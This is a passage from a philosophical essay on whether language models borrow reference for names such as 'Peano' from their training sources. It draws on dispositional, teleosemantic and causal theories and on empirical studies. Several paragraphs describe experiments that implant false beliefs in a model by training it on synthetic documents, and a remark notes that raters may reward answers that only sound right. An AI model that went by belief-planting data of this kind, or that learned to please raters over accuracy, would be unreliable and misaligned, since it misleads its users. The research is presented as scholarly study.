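A dispositionalist can say that what the woman means depends on how she would answer in ideal conditions, with unlimited time, memory and attention. Kripke replies that nobody knows what she would say with an enormously enlarged brain, and that she might go mad. Jerry Fodor thought this reply demanded too much. In *A Theory of Content* (1990), he pointed out that scientists use the ideal gas law without knowing everything that would happen if a gas met the law's conditions.

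Kripke's charge of circularity is harder to answer. Ideal conditions have to exclude mistakes, and a mistake is an answer that doesn't fit what the speaker means, so the account relies on what it was supposed to explain. Again, the account works better for a borrowed name than for "plus", because we can describe Luke's ideal conditions without mentioning what he means. He has read everything written by the people he got the name from, remembers it, and has time to compare his use with theirs. For a model, the ideal conditions might be that the relevant documents are in its context and it always picks the most probable token.

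But somebody has to choose these conditions over others. A flatterer also has ideal conditions, in which he knows exactly what his listener wants to hear. A chatbot's behaviour in the library is no more its own than its behaviour toward a user it is trying to please, so favouring the library assumes that its sources set the standard for its usage. Departing from ideal behaviour also isn't enough to make something an error, since real gases depart from the ideal gas law without making mistakes.

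Jared Warren offers a different reply in *Killing Kripkenstein's Monster* (2020). He holds that a complex disposition can consist of simpler ones exercised in sequence. To add 68 and 57, the woman adds 8 and 7, writes 5, carries 1, and then adds 6, 5 and 1. She is disposed to do each of these steps. Repeating them gives the sum of numbers of any length, including numbers too long for her to add in a lifetime. None of the steps involves checking whether a number has reached 57.

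This is a good answer to the objection from finitude. A language model's output is also a long sequence of short steps, so the reply might explain how a model's finite dispositions cover indefinitely many sentences about Peano. But forgetting to carry is a component disposition too. If the woman does it once in twenty sums, Warren needs a reason to leave it out of the rule she is following. Applying his reply to a model requires a similar reason to leave out whatever component leads it to confuse Peano with his colleague. Facts about the components are also only facts about what she or the model will do.

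### Functions from learning and selection

A heart that beats too irregularly to move blood is malfunctioning. Its present dispositions don't explain why this is a malfunction, because it is disposed to beat that way. On a widely held view, its history does explain it, since hearts exist because earlier hearts pumped blood, and so their function is to pump blood.

Fred Dretske applied this idea to learning in *Explaining Behavior* (1988). Suppose a bird eats an orange butterfly, finds it bitter, and then avoids orange butterflies. Some state in its brain has come to control its behaviour because of what that state indicated. On Dretske's account, learning has given the state the function of indicating that thing. If that function is to indicate bitter butterflies, the state fails when the bird avoids a harmless orange one, and the bird has made a mistake even though nobody intended it to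 avoid only bitter butterflies.

Ruth Millikan, from whom Wheeler took the term "proper function", used a similar idea against Kripke's sceptic in *Truth Rules, Hoverflies, and the Kripke-Wittgenstein Paradox* (1990). A male hoverfly intercepts a female by turning through an angle that depends on how her image moves across his eye. This rule covers flight paths no hoverfly has ever encountered. His ancestors' flights also fit many quus-like rules, but none of those would explain why the ancestors caught their mates, and Millikan identifies the function by what explains that success. Her earlier book *Language, Thought, and Other Biological Categories* (1984) has a more useful example, which depends on the popular belief that chameleons match their surroundings. The function of the colour-changing mechanism is to match whatever the chameleon is sitting on. If the chameleon turns the wrong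 colour on a surface unlike any its ancestors met, the mechanism has still failed.

This answers more of Kripke's argument than the other replies do. The explanation of why a state persists extends to new cases, and it excludes the state's errors, because those didn't help it persist. It also yields a modest kind of "supposed to". Coelho Mollo and Millière, following Karen Neander, call this "descriptive normativity" and consider it essential to representation, since nothing can represent the world unless it can get the world wrong. For example, cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges may also respond to the illusory edges of a Kanizsa triangle, a figure whose sides aren't drawn.

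Suppose that some state in a language model controls its use of "Peano", and that training kept this state because it made the model use the name as its sources do. If the model later uses "Peano" for Frege, the state has malfunctioned. The state keeps its function after training ends, just as an elderly person's heart still has the function of pumping. So if damage to a deployed model's weights changed its use of "Peano" in this way, the new use would be an error, even though nothing would correct it.

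Pretraining arguably selects some states over others, although it differs from natural selection. Natural selection keeps variants that have already succeeded, while training adjusts a single network in the direction calculated to reduce the loss. But a state that has lasted through millions of updates has done so partly because changes that weakened it would have raised the loss, and later updates would have tended to reverse them. This resembles the bird's learning more than evolution, and Dretske thought learning was enough.

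### What training selects for

The bird's state was a sign of both orange and bitterness, and it isn't obvious which it has the function of indicating. Training raises the same difficulty on a larger scale. A model's state may have persisted because it matched source usage, because it lowered the loss, or because people liked the answers it helped to produce.

In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) denies that pretraining gives a model any function directed at the world. He imagines training a model on a sophisticated artificial language in which no expression stands for anything. The model would plausibly predict the next token very well and write new text in the same style. Since the training would work just as well when the words stand for nothing, it is hard to see how it could give a model's states the function of tracking things.

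That may be right about the world, but deference is directed at other people's use of words, and Grindrod's imaginary model would have been selected for matching that use. It resembles the pupils whose teacher made up a story about "George Smith". Still, the example shows that putting "Peano" where the sources would put it is a different function from using it for whomever the sources use it for. The first function is easier to defend because the loss depends only on where words occur.

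Coelho Mollo and Millière give some reason to think that the gap is narrower than it looks. In *The Vector Grounding Problem* (2026), they hold that a state refers to something if it carries information about that thing, perhaps through a long causal chain, and if selection has given it the function of doing so. They suggest that pretraining alone can sometimes give states this function. Models trained only to predict moves in a board game develop states that encode the position on the board and affect the predicted moves. These states presumably persist because tracking the board helps with prediction. Similarly, a text about Peano the mathematician continues differently from one about some other Peano, so it would help a model to track which man the text concerns. A state that did this would be much closer to having the function of using the name for the right person.

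They make this claim tentatively, and mainly about formally constrained domains such as games, where, unlike in biography, a few rules determine what can come next. They also warn that the contents of a model's states may be "alien", because training rewards the model for tracking whatever helps with prediction, which need not correspond to our concepts. A state that is active when a text mentions Peano might have the function of tracking Italian logicians of around 1900. It would still be performing that function correctly if the model credited Peano with a colleague's theorem.

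A model mostly lowers its loss by matching usage more closely. Neander discussed a similar case, in which a change in an antelope's blood lets it take up more oxygen and so live at higher altitudes. Selection favoured the change for both effects, and one is the means to the other. Similarly, a state that improves a model's predictions about Peano lowers the loss by bringing them closer to what people wrote, so it seems acceptable to describe its function either as lowering the loss or as matching usage. The two can conflict when the network lacks the capacity to be accurate about everything, because it can sometimes lower its total loss by giving up accuracy about a particular name.

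Pleasing raters is a more serious rival. Coelho Mollo and Millière treat post-training as the clearest way for a model to acquire functions directed at the world. When developers train a model to give accurate answers, states that help it do so persist because they carry information about how things are. This would help with names too, since a rater who checks whether Peano taught in Turin reads "Peano" as the name of Peano, and a model that used it for somebody else would tend to score lower. But a rater who doesn't check will reward an answer that merely sounds right, and the state that produced it will then persist because the answer sounded right.

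Grindrod finds it odd that fine-tuning should make the difference between meaning something and meaning nothing, because he regards it as marginal. Pretraining produced the abilities that impress people, and GPT-3 outperformed earlier fine-tuned models on many tasks before anyone had fine-tuned it. But a small step can confer a function, as cutting the last notch in a key determines which door the key is for. Fine-tuning is also less marginal than it was. In their summary of the 2026 paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière say that it has become more and more central to what models can do.

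Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’?*, objects that a model is selected for producing adequate language, and so borrows any connection with the world from its human raters. A frog's selection history, by contrast, ties it directly to flies, because a frog whose detector misfires at shadows goes hungry. This is a real problem if the question is whether a model has an independent connection with the world, but it is hardly an objection to reference borrowing, because Luke's connection with Peano also comes from other people.

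Post-training comes last, so it might also replace the functions that pretraining gave the model's states. Peter Godfrey-Smith proposed in *A Modern History Theory of Functions* (1994) that a trait's function depends on what selection has recently kept it for. By that measure, a state could lose its function, like a vestigial organ, if post-training leaves it alone only because nothing tests it. This is quite possible for an obscure name, but it seems unlikely for one as common as "Paris", since raters would notice the bad answers of a model that no longer linked the name to the right city.

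### Whose standard it is

A standard can apply to something because of a process that took place outside it and ended long ago. Natural selection gave the frog's eyes and tongue their function, and although no frog contains that process, a frog that strikes at a speck of dirt has made a mistake of its own. So the standard could be the model's even though the comparison with the source took place during training, in a separate program that developers don't deploy.

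Kripke's view of machines suggests a different answer. In his book on Wittgenstein, he considers the idea that an adding machine embodies addition, and replies that whether a machine is malfunctioning depends on what its designer intended. The drifting thermostat fits this view. Wheeler accepts something like it for language models. *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* credits Darwin with separating what a thing is supposed to do from what somebody designed it to do, but Wheeler thinks the two coincide again in language models, because their designers' intentions succeeded.

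Dog breeding is perhaps a better comparison than the frog or the adding machine. Breeders chose pointers for their habit of standing still and facing game, and a pointer that chases a pheasant instead fails to do what its ancestors were kept for. The breeders' purposes shaped the selection, but the function now belongs to the dog's behaviour and would remain even if every breeder lost interest in hunting. Developers likewise choose the loss and the text for their own purposes, and training then keeps whatever states lower that loss. On this view, even a model that a company trained only to compress its archives would have states with the function of matching usage.

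The standard may also belong to the words themselves. For Millikan, as Grindrod explains, people keep copying a word because its use benefits both speakers and hearers, and what it did for them in the past gives it its function. A declarative sentence's function is to produce a true belief in the hearer, and it keeps that function even when the hearer doesn't believe it. Grindrod argues that a model's words belong to the same lineage as the words people use. Pretraining makes a model sensitive to the factors that led people to use a word, so the word's function helps to explain why the model produces it. A word's function doesn't help to explain an ant's trail, or the output of a simple program that always picks the word that most often follows the last one.

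The lineage of a name's use explains how a model's sentence about Peano can be false, but very little is needed for a sentence to be false in this way. A photocopy of a false sentence is also false, and nobody would say that the copier had misused a name. The lineage sets a standard of correctness for the words, but for the model itself to be subject to that standard, it needs the kind of function that learning confers.

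Grindrod also adapts an idea from Gareth Evans's later work that makes it less strange for the standard to lie outside the model. Evans distinguished the producers of a naming practice, who can recognize the bearer and add first-hand information about him, from its consumers, who only receive that information. On Grindrod's account, language models are always consumers, but so is everyone alive today with respect to "Aristotle". A consumer can use the name wrongly even though she could never have checked her use against the man.

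None of these accounts provides what the woman with the photograph has, a standard she takes as her own. Discovering that she has departed from it gives her a reason to change the caption. A state can fail to perform its function, but the function doesn't make that failure matter to the system that contains the state. Anyone who thinks that borrowing a reference requires a standard like the woman's should reject the functional account, and will probably also have to deny that very small children borrow names. If borrowing requires only something that makes an odd use of "Peano" a failed use of his name, a function conferred by training could provide it without any intention.

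### A fluent invention

Suppose forty documents in a corpus mention Clara Venturi, an imaginary Italian mathematician, and all of them say she studied in Padua. The corpus also mentions thousands of other Italian mathematicians of her generation, most of whom studied in Pisa. When someone asks a model trained on this corpus where Venturi studied, it answers Pisa and adds a sentence about her teachers there. Anyone who knew only the general pattern in the corpus would guess Pisa too, but every document that mentions Venturi contradicts that answer.

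If the state behind this answer has the function of matching what the sources say about Venturi, it has failed. If its function is to lower the loss, the result is less clear. Suppose the model gives "Padua" a probability of 30% in those forty contexts. Its loss on the word is then about 1.20 each time, compared with almost zero if it were nearly certain. But a network has a limited number of weights, and the ones needed to remember Venturi might reduce the loss more if used for something else. The network with the lowest total loss for its size may well be one that guesses Pisa. A rater who has never heard of Venturi may also prefer the invented answer to an admission of ignorance, in which case a state with the function of pleasing raters has succeeded. Wheeler can say that the model has failed, because its designers wanted truths.

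The model has not misused Venturi's name under any of these descriptions. Its sentence is false about her, as Luke's was about Peano, and it can be false about her only if the name refers to her. But if the corpus also contains a physicist called Carla Venturi, who studied in Pisa, and the model has confused the two women, there is some reason to say that it has applied Clara's name to Carla.

The loss penalizes a wrong university and a confusion of two people in the same way, and it may penalize a harmless choice of words more. If one writer says that Venturi "read" mathematics in Padua and the model gave that verb a probability of only 5%, the loss on it is about 3.00, more than twice the loss on "Padua". People treat the two mistakes differently. When Luke learns that Gödel proved the incompleteness theorem, he gives up a belief about Peano and goes on using the name as before. The woman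 with the photograph keeps all her beliefs about Peano and moves his name to a different picture.

The model's confusion of Clara with Carla is a malfunction in its use of a name only if training preserved some state because that state tracked whom a text was about. Forty documents may be too few to produce such a state for Clara Venturi alone. An intention doesn't have this limitation, since Luke's general intention to use names as others do covered "Peano" the first time he read it. The closest equivalent in a model would be a general capacity to keep the bearers of names apart, which training had strengthened on thousands of better-known people. That capacity could fail with Clara Venturi even though training hardly involved her, just as a chameleon's skin can fail to match an unfamiliar surface. If the model has learned only a separate habit for each famous name, it has no such capacity,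 and confusing the two women breaks no standard that training gave it for using their names.

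## Which usage is followed when sources differ or a speaker departs

A model that can distinguish two mathematicians called Venturi still has to write about one rather than the other. When people use a word in different ways, a speaker can't simply use it as others do. Her intention seems to determine whose usage she follows, and it also lets her stop following anyone's.

### Sita and the bat

Hattiangadi and Schoubye begin their case for intentions with an ambiguous word. Sita says, "A bat is stuck in the window." Here "bat" could be the noun for a flying mammal or the unrelated noun for a piece of sporting equipment. They hold that what Sita says depends on which noun she intends.

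Listeners usually have no trouble telling which usage a speaker is following, so someone might reply that the situation settles it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye's best answer is a case in which the situation points to the wrong usage. Sita mistakes a cricket bat in a window for an animal and calls it a "bat". Everyone else can see that it is a cricket bat, so her listeners naturally think she has said something true. Hattiangadi and Schoubye expect most people to judge that she said something false. If that is right, the clues available to listeners don't determine what a word stands for.

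When Sita repeats an overheard remark without knowing which kind of bat was meant, her word takes its sense from the person she overheard. But if she saw the thing herself and couldn't tell which kind of bat it was, it would be odd for her to say flatly that a bat was stuck there, because she would be speaking for herself and couldn't leave the choice of sense to a source.

A model that summarizes a letter about a bat in a window is in much the same position as the Sita who overheard the remark. But when the model writes a new sentence, no single earlier remark can determine which sense of "bat" it uses, because it learned the word from many sentences about both animals and sport. If the model has no intentions, context is the obvious remaining candidate for what determines the sense.

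Hattiangadi and Schoubye consider a chatbot that answers a question about flying mammals by saying that a bat is a mammal that can fly. They think there is no fact about what "bat" means here, and that readers choose the animal because the answer would otherwise be irrelevant. But the question also helped cause the model to write "bat". The misperception case shows only that clues for listeners aren't enough, and what mattered there was the thought that led Sita to speak. So a context could select a sense without an intention if it produced a state in the model that played the same role as that thought.

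### One vector or many

Hattiangadi and Schoubye's claim that a model encodes "bat" identically in every sentence is true only of the initial vector. Most current language models are *transformers*, networks in which each layer then adds information from earlier tokens. By the middle of the network, the vector for "bat" after "the vampire" may be quite different from the one after "he swung his cricket".

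Scott, Pat and Liesaputra (2026), in *Divergent large language model predictions from convergent representations in ambiguous word pairs*, measured such differences for about 160 pairs of sentences containing homonyms, using three models with up to 32 billion weights. They used cosine distance, which is 0 for vectors that point the same way and 2 for opposite ones. In a Llama model with three billion weights, the median distance between a homonym's two vectors was 0.55 in the middle layers. For comparison, the median was 0.22 for words used in the same sense, such as "cat" in "The cat chased the mouse" and "The mouse chased the cat". Those sentences also share a topic, so some of the gap may reflect a change of topic, but the homonym vectors are still far from identical.

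The differences also affect what the model writes. Scott and colleagues moved a word's vector from one sentence into the other and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens then matched those of the first sentence. In early layers, only a quarter to a third matched, and the pairs could share that many without any swap. Between two thirds and four fifths matched in middle layers, and about 95% in late layers. The late-layer figure is less impressive than it looks, because a model computes its next token from the final vector, so a swap just before that step transfers most of the prediction. The middle layers are better evidence because the rest of the original sentence could still influence the prediction after the swap.

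One of their examples, the pair "I went to the bank for money" and "I went to the bank for fishing", is puzzling because these models process text from left to right and the sentences are the same up to "bank". The vectors at that word would therefore be identical. Pairs in which the clue comes first, such as "grizzly bear" and "couldn't bear", are a fairer test.

The result refutes the claim about identical encoding. It doesn't show that the model has Sita's concept of an animal, since the vector also carries other information about the preceding words. Sita also has the thought before she says the word, while the experiment concerns words that a model has already read. When a model writes "bat", the vector for the previous token produces the word, and the model then reads the word back and interprets it in context. The two steps will normally agree, but no single thought like Sita's guarantees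 that they will.

### Water and oxygen

Context can help only if there are definite practices to choose between. Ostertag (2025), in *Language Models and Externalism*, doubts that a word's history provides them. He is responding to Mandelkern and Linzen, who suggest that a word's "natural history", meaning the causal links between a community's use of the word and what it stands for, may be enough for reference.

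Putnam's Twin Earth is a planet just like ours except that its rivers contain a different liquid, XYZ, which looks and tastes like water. On a historical account of reference, our word "water" refers to H2O and not to XYZ because only H2O figures in the word's history. Ostertag accepts this answer but asks why the word refers to H2O and not to oxygen. Wherever there was water there was also oxygen, so both figure in the history. He holds that an explanation of why one thing happened rather than another must cite a difference between them. For example, John developed paresis, a late complication of syphilis, and José and Maryan didn't, because only John had untreated syphilis. The history of "water" contains no such difference between H2O and oxygen.

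Ostertag then tries adding deference to chemists. Chemists use "water" around H2O, but that means they also use it around oxygen, so he next suggests that they use it only for pure samples of H2O. But a chemist who asks for a glass of water at lunch isn't asking for a pure sample, so Ostertag limits the proposal to scientific exchanges. Ordinary speakers would then have to defer to the right class of chemists' uses, and it is hard to see how they could do this without beliefs or intentions. Even in the laboratory, a chemist who needs a warm water bath and one studying the effects of isotopes may want different things when they ask for water. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* raises a similar worry, that natural history makes reference look like nothing more than a link from a word back to an object.

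Part of the difficulty is explaining how a word first gets its reference, which is a problem for its original users as well as for borrowers. Peano's left hand was always present when he was, yet Luke's "Peano" refers to the man, presumably because the people who named him were naming a baby and not a hand. If they settled what the name refers to, Luke needs only the right connection to their use.

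A model that follows usage also has more to go on than a word's history alone. People write that they drink water and breathe oxygen, and that oxygen feeds a fire while water puts it out. If they had used "water" for oxygen, they would have written different sentences, and a model trained on those sentences would use the word differently. This gives Ostertag a difference between H2O and oxygen. The argument relies on words such as "drink" and "breathe" already having their meanings, so it can't explain how a whole language gets its reference, but a borrower of one word doesn't need that explanation.

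Training may also lead a model to follow the right class of uses, because the model learns what people write in a given context. After a page about isotopes, it will tend to follow chemists who study isotopes, and after a recipe it will follow cooks, without having to decide whom to defer to. If cooks defer to chemists about what water is, as Putnam thought, the model gets from cooks a word whose reference already depends on chemists.

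### Two people called David Marsh

The choice is starker for names, because one "John" differs from another only in the person named. In *Semantics and the Ambiguity of Proper Names*, Devitt asks what makes a particular use of "John" designate one John out of millions, and bases his answer on the causal theory of names.

Cappelen and Dever apply Evans's idea of a dominant causal source to AI systems. Hattiangadi and Schoubye think this causal answer fails for models. Millions of people are called Muhammad, and perhaps none of them is the dominant source of what a model learned about the name. Or perhaps a famous boxer is, and then the model would refer to the boxer even when telling some other Muhammad his credit score.

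Suppose a corpus mentions "David Marsh" in 1,000 passages, of which 600 are about a composer from Leeds and 400 are about a botanist from Perth. The word "moss" appears in half of the passages about the botanist and 1% of those about the composer. So 206 of the passages contain "moss", and 200 of those (97%) are about the botanist. A model that has learned these proportions will describe the botanist after a sentence about moss, even though the composer dominates the corpus. It therefore makes more sense to ask which source dominates in a given context than which dominates the corpus. The customer with the credit score isn't in the corpus. His name comes from the bank's record, which is in the model's context, and the rest of the message is about that record.

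If a user asks only where David Marsh was born, the context doesn't show which David Marsh is meant. The model might answer "Leeds" about 60% of the time and "Perth" the rest. Suppose it writes "David Marsh was born in Leeds" and goes on to describe his symphonies. The random draw that produced "Leeds" determined whom the rest of the text described, but the model had already written the name. Unless the user had one of the men in mind and the model's use of the name takes its reference from the question, nothing seems to make that first "David Marsh" the composer's name.

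The hardest case is an answer that mixes information about the two men, such as "David Marsh, who was born in Leeds, wrote two symphonies and described eleven species of moss." If the name refers to the dominant source, this is a partly false statement about the composer. But then another 300 web pages about the botanist would make it a partly false statement about the botanist, and it is strange for the number of web pages to determine whom the sentence is about. Saying that the name refers to nobody is also unsatisfying, because each part of the sentence comes from texts about a real man.

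Hartry Field proposed in 1973 that a word can *partially* denote two things. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both assignments, and false if it is false on both. The blended sentence is then false, since neither man did all of these things, while "David Marsh published something" is true. This seems the best description of the case. The same applies to a student who copied the sentence from a dictionary whose editor had confused the two men. The student may have intended to use the name as the editor did, but the editor didn't use it for just one man.

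### When usage drifts by mistake

People can also move a name to a new bearer without noticing. "Madagascar" was once a name for part of the African mainland. Marco Polo misunderstood this and applied the name to the island, believing he was following local usage. Gareth Evans used the case against Kripke in 1973. In *Proper name change* (1998), the problem is that historical chains connect us to Polo and Polo to the mainland, so our "Madagascar" should still name part of the mainland.

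Polo intended to defer, but the name came to refer to something else. The case also causes trouble for Koch's view that an established user keeps a name's reference unless she intends to use it differently, because nobody had such an intention. Koch's own earlier work also counts against this view. In *Folk Intuitions about Reference Change and the Causal Theory of Reference*, Koch and Wiegmann (2022) gave people stories in which speakers constantly misapply a word such as "water" or "salt" to a different substance. People tended to judge that the word's reference had switched. Koch and Wiegmann took this as evidence against Kripke's view and provisional evidence for the rival view of Evans and Devitt. For models, Koch can fall back on his adaptation of Evans.

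Santambrogio (2014), in *Did Madagascar undergo a change in referent?*, argues instead that the mistake created a new name and the old one never changed its referent. That would preserve Kripke's chain, but we would still need to explain how people can create a name while trying to use an old one.

A model trained on modern text uses "Madagascar" for the island because modern writers do. But the same kind of training would have fitted the model to Polo's mistake like any other usage, in proportion to how often writers made it.

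But a common mistake doesn't always change what a name refers to. Even if nearly everyone credited Gödel with a theorem Schmidt proved, "Gödel" would still name Gödel. *Madagascar revisited* (2014) explains the difference between this case and that of "Madagascar" by distinguishing *de re* intentions, which concern a particular thing, from *de dicto* ones, which concern whatever fits a description. The idea is presumably that people who sail to the island and map it mean that very island by "Madagascar", while nobody who admires Gödel for the theorem has any such thought about Schmidt.

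This matters because models can now make Polo's mistake themselves. Suppose a chatbot often uses one village's name for a neighbouring village, travel websites copy the error, and later models learn from the websites. If tourists then visit the neighbouring village and call it by that name, the name probably now refers to it, just as "Madagascar" changed its reference. If instead only models repeat the error, adding details until the description fits no village, their usage has drifted just as far. But no one is dealing with a new bearer of the name, so it is more natural to say that there are now many false sentences about the original village.

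### An aardvark in the conversation

Kripke's aardvark owner deliberately gives the name "Napoleon" a new bearer. Koch claims that such cases cannot occur in language models because of how developers build them. Any user can apparently refute this in one message: "I have a pet aardvark. Call him Napoleon." When the model replies that Napoleon will need plenty of loose soil to dig in, it is plainly using the name for the aardvark, not the emperor.

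But unlike the owner, the model hasn't decided to give the name a new bearer. It is in the same position as the receptionist who writes "Napoleon, 3 p.m." in the vet's appointment book when the owner phones. She got the name from him and uses it as he does, not as historians do. If the user had named a tortoise, the model's "Napoleon" would have stood for the tortoise. Koch already allows that a chatbot can borrow a name from a user for the length of a chat, so the example doesn't refute him, but it does show that a model's training text isn't the only usage it follows. Its corpus is full of people who go along with requests like this one, so by deferring to the user it is also doing what its sources do.

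The model can also still use the name in the older way. If someone asks in the same chat who lost at Waterloo, it can answer "Napoleon" and mean the emperor, or at least produce a word that stands for him. The owner can do this too, so both now have two uses of the name, and context determines which one applies, as it did for "bat".

An invented name is a harder case for Koch, because the model has no one to borrow it from. When Lederman and Mahowald asked GPT-4 for a new name for a historical figure, GPT-4 chose both the figure, Robespierre, and the name, "Marion Starlight". They consider the reply that the user's intention still determined what the name referred to, since the user may have meant it to stand for whomever the text best described. Against this, they imagine a program that generates prompts at random and happens to produce the same request, with nobody intending anything. They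 judge that "Marion Starlight" would still refer to Robespierre.

That judgment won't persuade anyone who thinks reference needs an intention, because they will say that the model has responded to something like the ants' trail. For those who share the judgment, the thought experiment rules out the user as the source of the name's reference, so the source must be in the model, its training or its text. One candidate is the description, which fits Robespierre. Koch accepts that a model could in principle introduce a name by giving a description, much as Le Verrier may have named Neptune. But a description that accompanies a name doesn't automatically fix its reference, or Luke's "Peano" would have named Gödel. A person who invents a name makes the description fix its reference by stipulating that it does. If models can't stipulate, Koch needs a substitute for stipulating as well as one for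 deferring. Continuity with earlier usage can't be the substitute for stipulating, because "Marion Starlight" has no earlier usage.

Models can also reuse an old name without being asked. Suppose a model is repairing a large program on its own and keeps notes. One fault returns each time the model removes it, so it begins to call the fault "Napoleon" in its notes. The model later writes that Napoleon is back in the payment module. If this entry is about anything, it is about the fault, and an engineer could use it to find the fault. Programmers give old names to new things in notes like these, so a model trained on their notes may well do so too. Koch can still call the departure unintentional, given his assumption about minds.

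Whether the model has done the intention's fifth job, allowing exit, depends on its later notes. The aardvark's owner decided to use "Napoleon" for his pet, and he keeps to that decision when he calls it in from the garden. If the model's later entries keep using "Napoleon" for the fault, and drop the name when the fault is gone, something in the model is doing at least part of what the owner's decision does. If they start to mention Elba and Josephine, the model never left the old practice of using the name for the emperor.

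## Behavioural tests for deference to source usage

In ordinary use, a model that defers to its sources writes much the same things as one that only reproduces them. A useful test needs a situation in which a deferring model would behave differently from one that doesn't defer, and mistakes provide the best such situations.

Suppose a chatbot that normally uses "Peano" for the logician starts applying the name to Frege halfway through a conversation. If it is imitating its training text, it will continue the mistake, as texts that confuse two people early on generally do. If it is complying with the user, it will return to the normal use when the user objects, but it would also have given up a correct use if the user had objected to that. If it is merely associating words, its use of the name will depend on the surrounding words, so a mention of Turin might be enough to bring Peano back.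 If it defers to its sources, it should respond mainly to evidence of how they use the name. It should also distinguish this from evidence about Peano himself, as Luke does when he gives up his false belief about Peano and goes on using the name.

Researchers have run many experiments that bear on these differences, but most of them concern facts, and names come in only indirectly.

### Changing the training text

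The most direct test of covariation is to change the text a model learns from and see whether its usage changes too. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, did something close to this with Llama 3.3 70B, which had already been through post-training. They used 24 false claims, one of which was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F, when the real figure is 350°F. For each claim, they described a world in which it was true and had a language model write 40,000 documents set in that world, including news articles and textbook passages. They mixed these with the same number of ordinary web pages and trained Llama on the mixture with a pretraining loss.

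The trained models used the claims in tasks that never mentioned them. Asked to write code for a smart oven or to estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, they tended to assume the higher temperature. They also held to most of the claims after a second model argued against them for four turns. When the researchers put a claim in the prompt instead of training on it, the model used it in similar tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) describes an attempt to close this gap by training a model to believe whatever facts its prompt supplies. This produced stronger beliefs than prompting alone, but they still gave way more easily in long arguments than beliefs from training documents.

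This is good evidence that training can provide the link that the intention to defer provides. The altered documents changed what the models wrote in situations that none of the documents described, and the change lasted better than one produced by a passage in the prompt. The same results are much weaker evidence about names. One of the false claims was that the golfer Dustin Johnson had turned down a move to LIV Golf, a new professional tour. Training on that claim changes how the model describes Johnson, not whom "Dustin Johnson" names. This resembles Luke's false belief about Peano, which suggests that the trained disposition can also preserve reference despite error, provided the model's name refers in the first place.

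An older experiment did change what names stood for. Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2023), in *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, replaced the names of famous people with random strings in the training text of Pythia, a small open model with 2.8 billion weights. The model might learn from one document that "xyz" was a queen, and from another that "xyz" meant Cleopatra. Each definition began with one of two tags, also random strings. Definitions with one tag always agreed with the questions and answers elsewhere in the training text, and those with the other tag never did. The tags worked like the titles of a good dictionary and a bad one, and the model could tell them apart only by comparing separate documents.

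The researchers then trained the model on new definitions for new strings, without any questions and answers to check them against. The model answered questions about the new strings better when their definitions carried the reliable tag, although nothing in this second round of training rewarded the difference. When the researchers made the good dictionary right only 95% of the time, the model followed its wrong definitions more than the bad dictionary's correct ones. It did so even though other training text contradicted the wrong definitions, a mistake that people who trust a good dictionary sometimes make too.

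This bears on selecting as well as linking, since the model had learned whose definitions to use. But the differences were small and the data artificial, and the researchers have no firm explanation for the effect. It also disappeared when the definition gave the person's name before the string, although "Cleopatra is xyz" means the same as "xyz is Cleopatra". The most serious problem is that when they asked directly whom a string named, the model did better on definitions with a third tag it had never seen than on those with the reliable one. That is hard to reconcile with the idea that it had learned to trust the good dictionary.

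### Which sources a model trusts

Later work on larger models mostly puts the sources in the prompt, and the results are mixed. In *Whose Facts Win?* (2026), models that received conflicting information preferred the more credible source, but repeating information could reverse their preference. In a test from *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), the prompt gave a predictor's answer to a question and stated the predictor's accuracy. The two models tested, a Gemma and a Qwen, shifted their answers toward the predictor's even when the stated accuracy was 0%. They also shifted more at 1% than at 5%, so they were hardly using the figure as a person would.

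Instructions to ignore a source also often fail. *The SMeL Test* (2025) gave models a reliable and an unreliable source to summarize, with instructions to disregard the unreliable one. When the reliable source was Reuters and the other was unknown, the unknown source influenced 43% of Llama 3.3 70B's summaries, 29% of GPT-4o's and 24% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. Newer models have replaced all three but may not be much better at this. *Information Discernment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that bigger and newer models had improved at telling true claims from false ones but not at giving more weight to reliable sources.

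These experiments are relevant to whether a model selects among sources, but they can't show that it selects whose *usage* to follow. A forum full of invented stories about Napoleon still uses his name for the emperor, so someone could borrow the name's reference there as successfully as from Reuters. Krasheninnikov and colleagues' small experiment is more informative about deference than the larger ones because its bad dictionary was unreliable about what names stand for.

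### Memory against a document

A person who knows a name well may read a text that uses it differently, and must then decide whether to follow the text. Researchers study a related problem in models, called *knowledge conflict*. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) distinguishes conflicts between a model's training and its prompt, conflicts between two passages in the prompt, and inconsistencies within what the model learned. In early work on the first kind, Longpre and colleagues (2021) replaced the answers in passages with different ones and found that models sometimes still gave the answers they had memorized.

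How often a model does this depends on how firmly it learned the fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that a Llama model followed a contradicting document in about 85% of cases when its training on the fact was weak, and in about 54% when it was strong. This applied when the model's own answer was also a factor, for example because it had already committed to it. The problem persists in more capable models. *Task Matters* (2025) reports that GPT-5.2 did about 31 points worse on tasks that required it to answer from a supplied text when the text contradicted what it had learned.

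Tests are more like real conversations when they include a user as well as a document. In *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions*, Li, Chu and colleagues (2026) gave two sets of multiple-choice questions to 27 models, including GPT-4o and the Llama 3 and Qwen3 families. The questions came with an answer from a user, an answer from a document, or both. The document's answer had more influence than the user's in 39 of the 54 combinations of model and question set. Post-training strengthened this preference, and in the Llama family it reversed an earlier preference for the user.

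Li and colleagues found that most of the models couldn't distinguish good information from bad, so their preference for documents over users doesn't show that they defer to sources. When a model's own answer was wrong and the user or document supplied the right one, it accepted the correction 78% to 90% of the time on average. When its own answer was right and the supplied one wrong, it kept its own only 31% to 41% of the time. A model like this tends to accept a correction whether it brings the model back to its sources' usage or leads it away.

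The experiments bear on selecting, because they show how much weight a model gives to what it learned in training and to the text in its prompt. They can't show whether a model treats its sources as setting a standard for how it uses words. For example, one of Li and colleagues' question sets consists of arithmetic problems, and someone who changes her answer to a sum from 12 to 14 has not changed what she means by "12".

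### New meanings for familiar words

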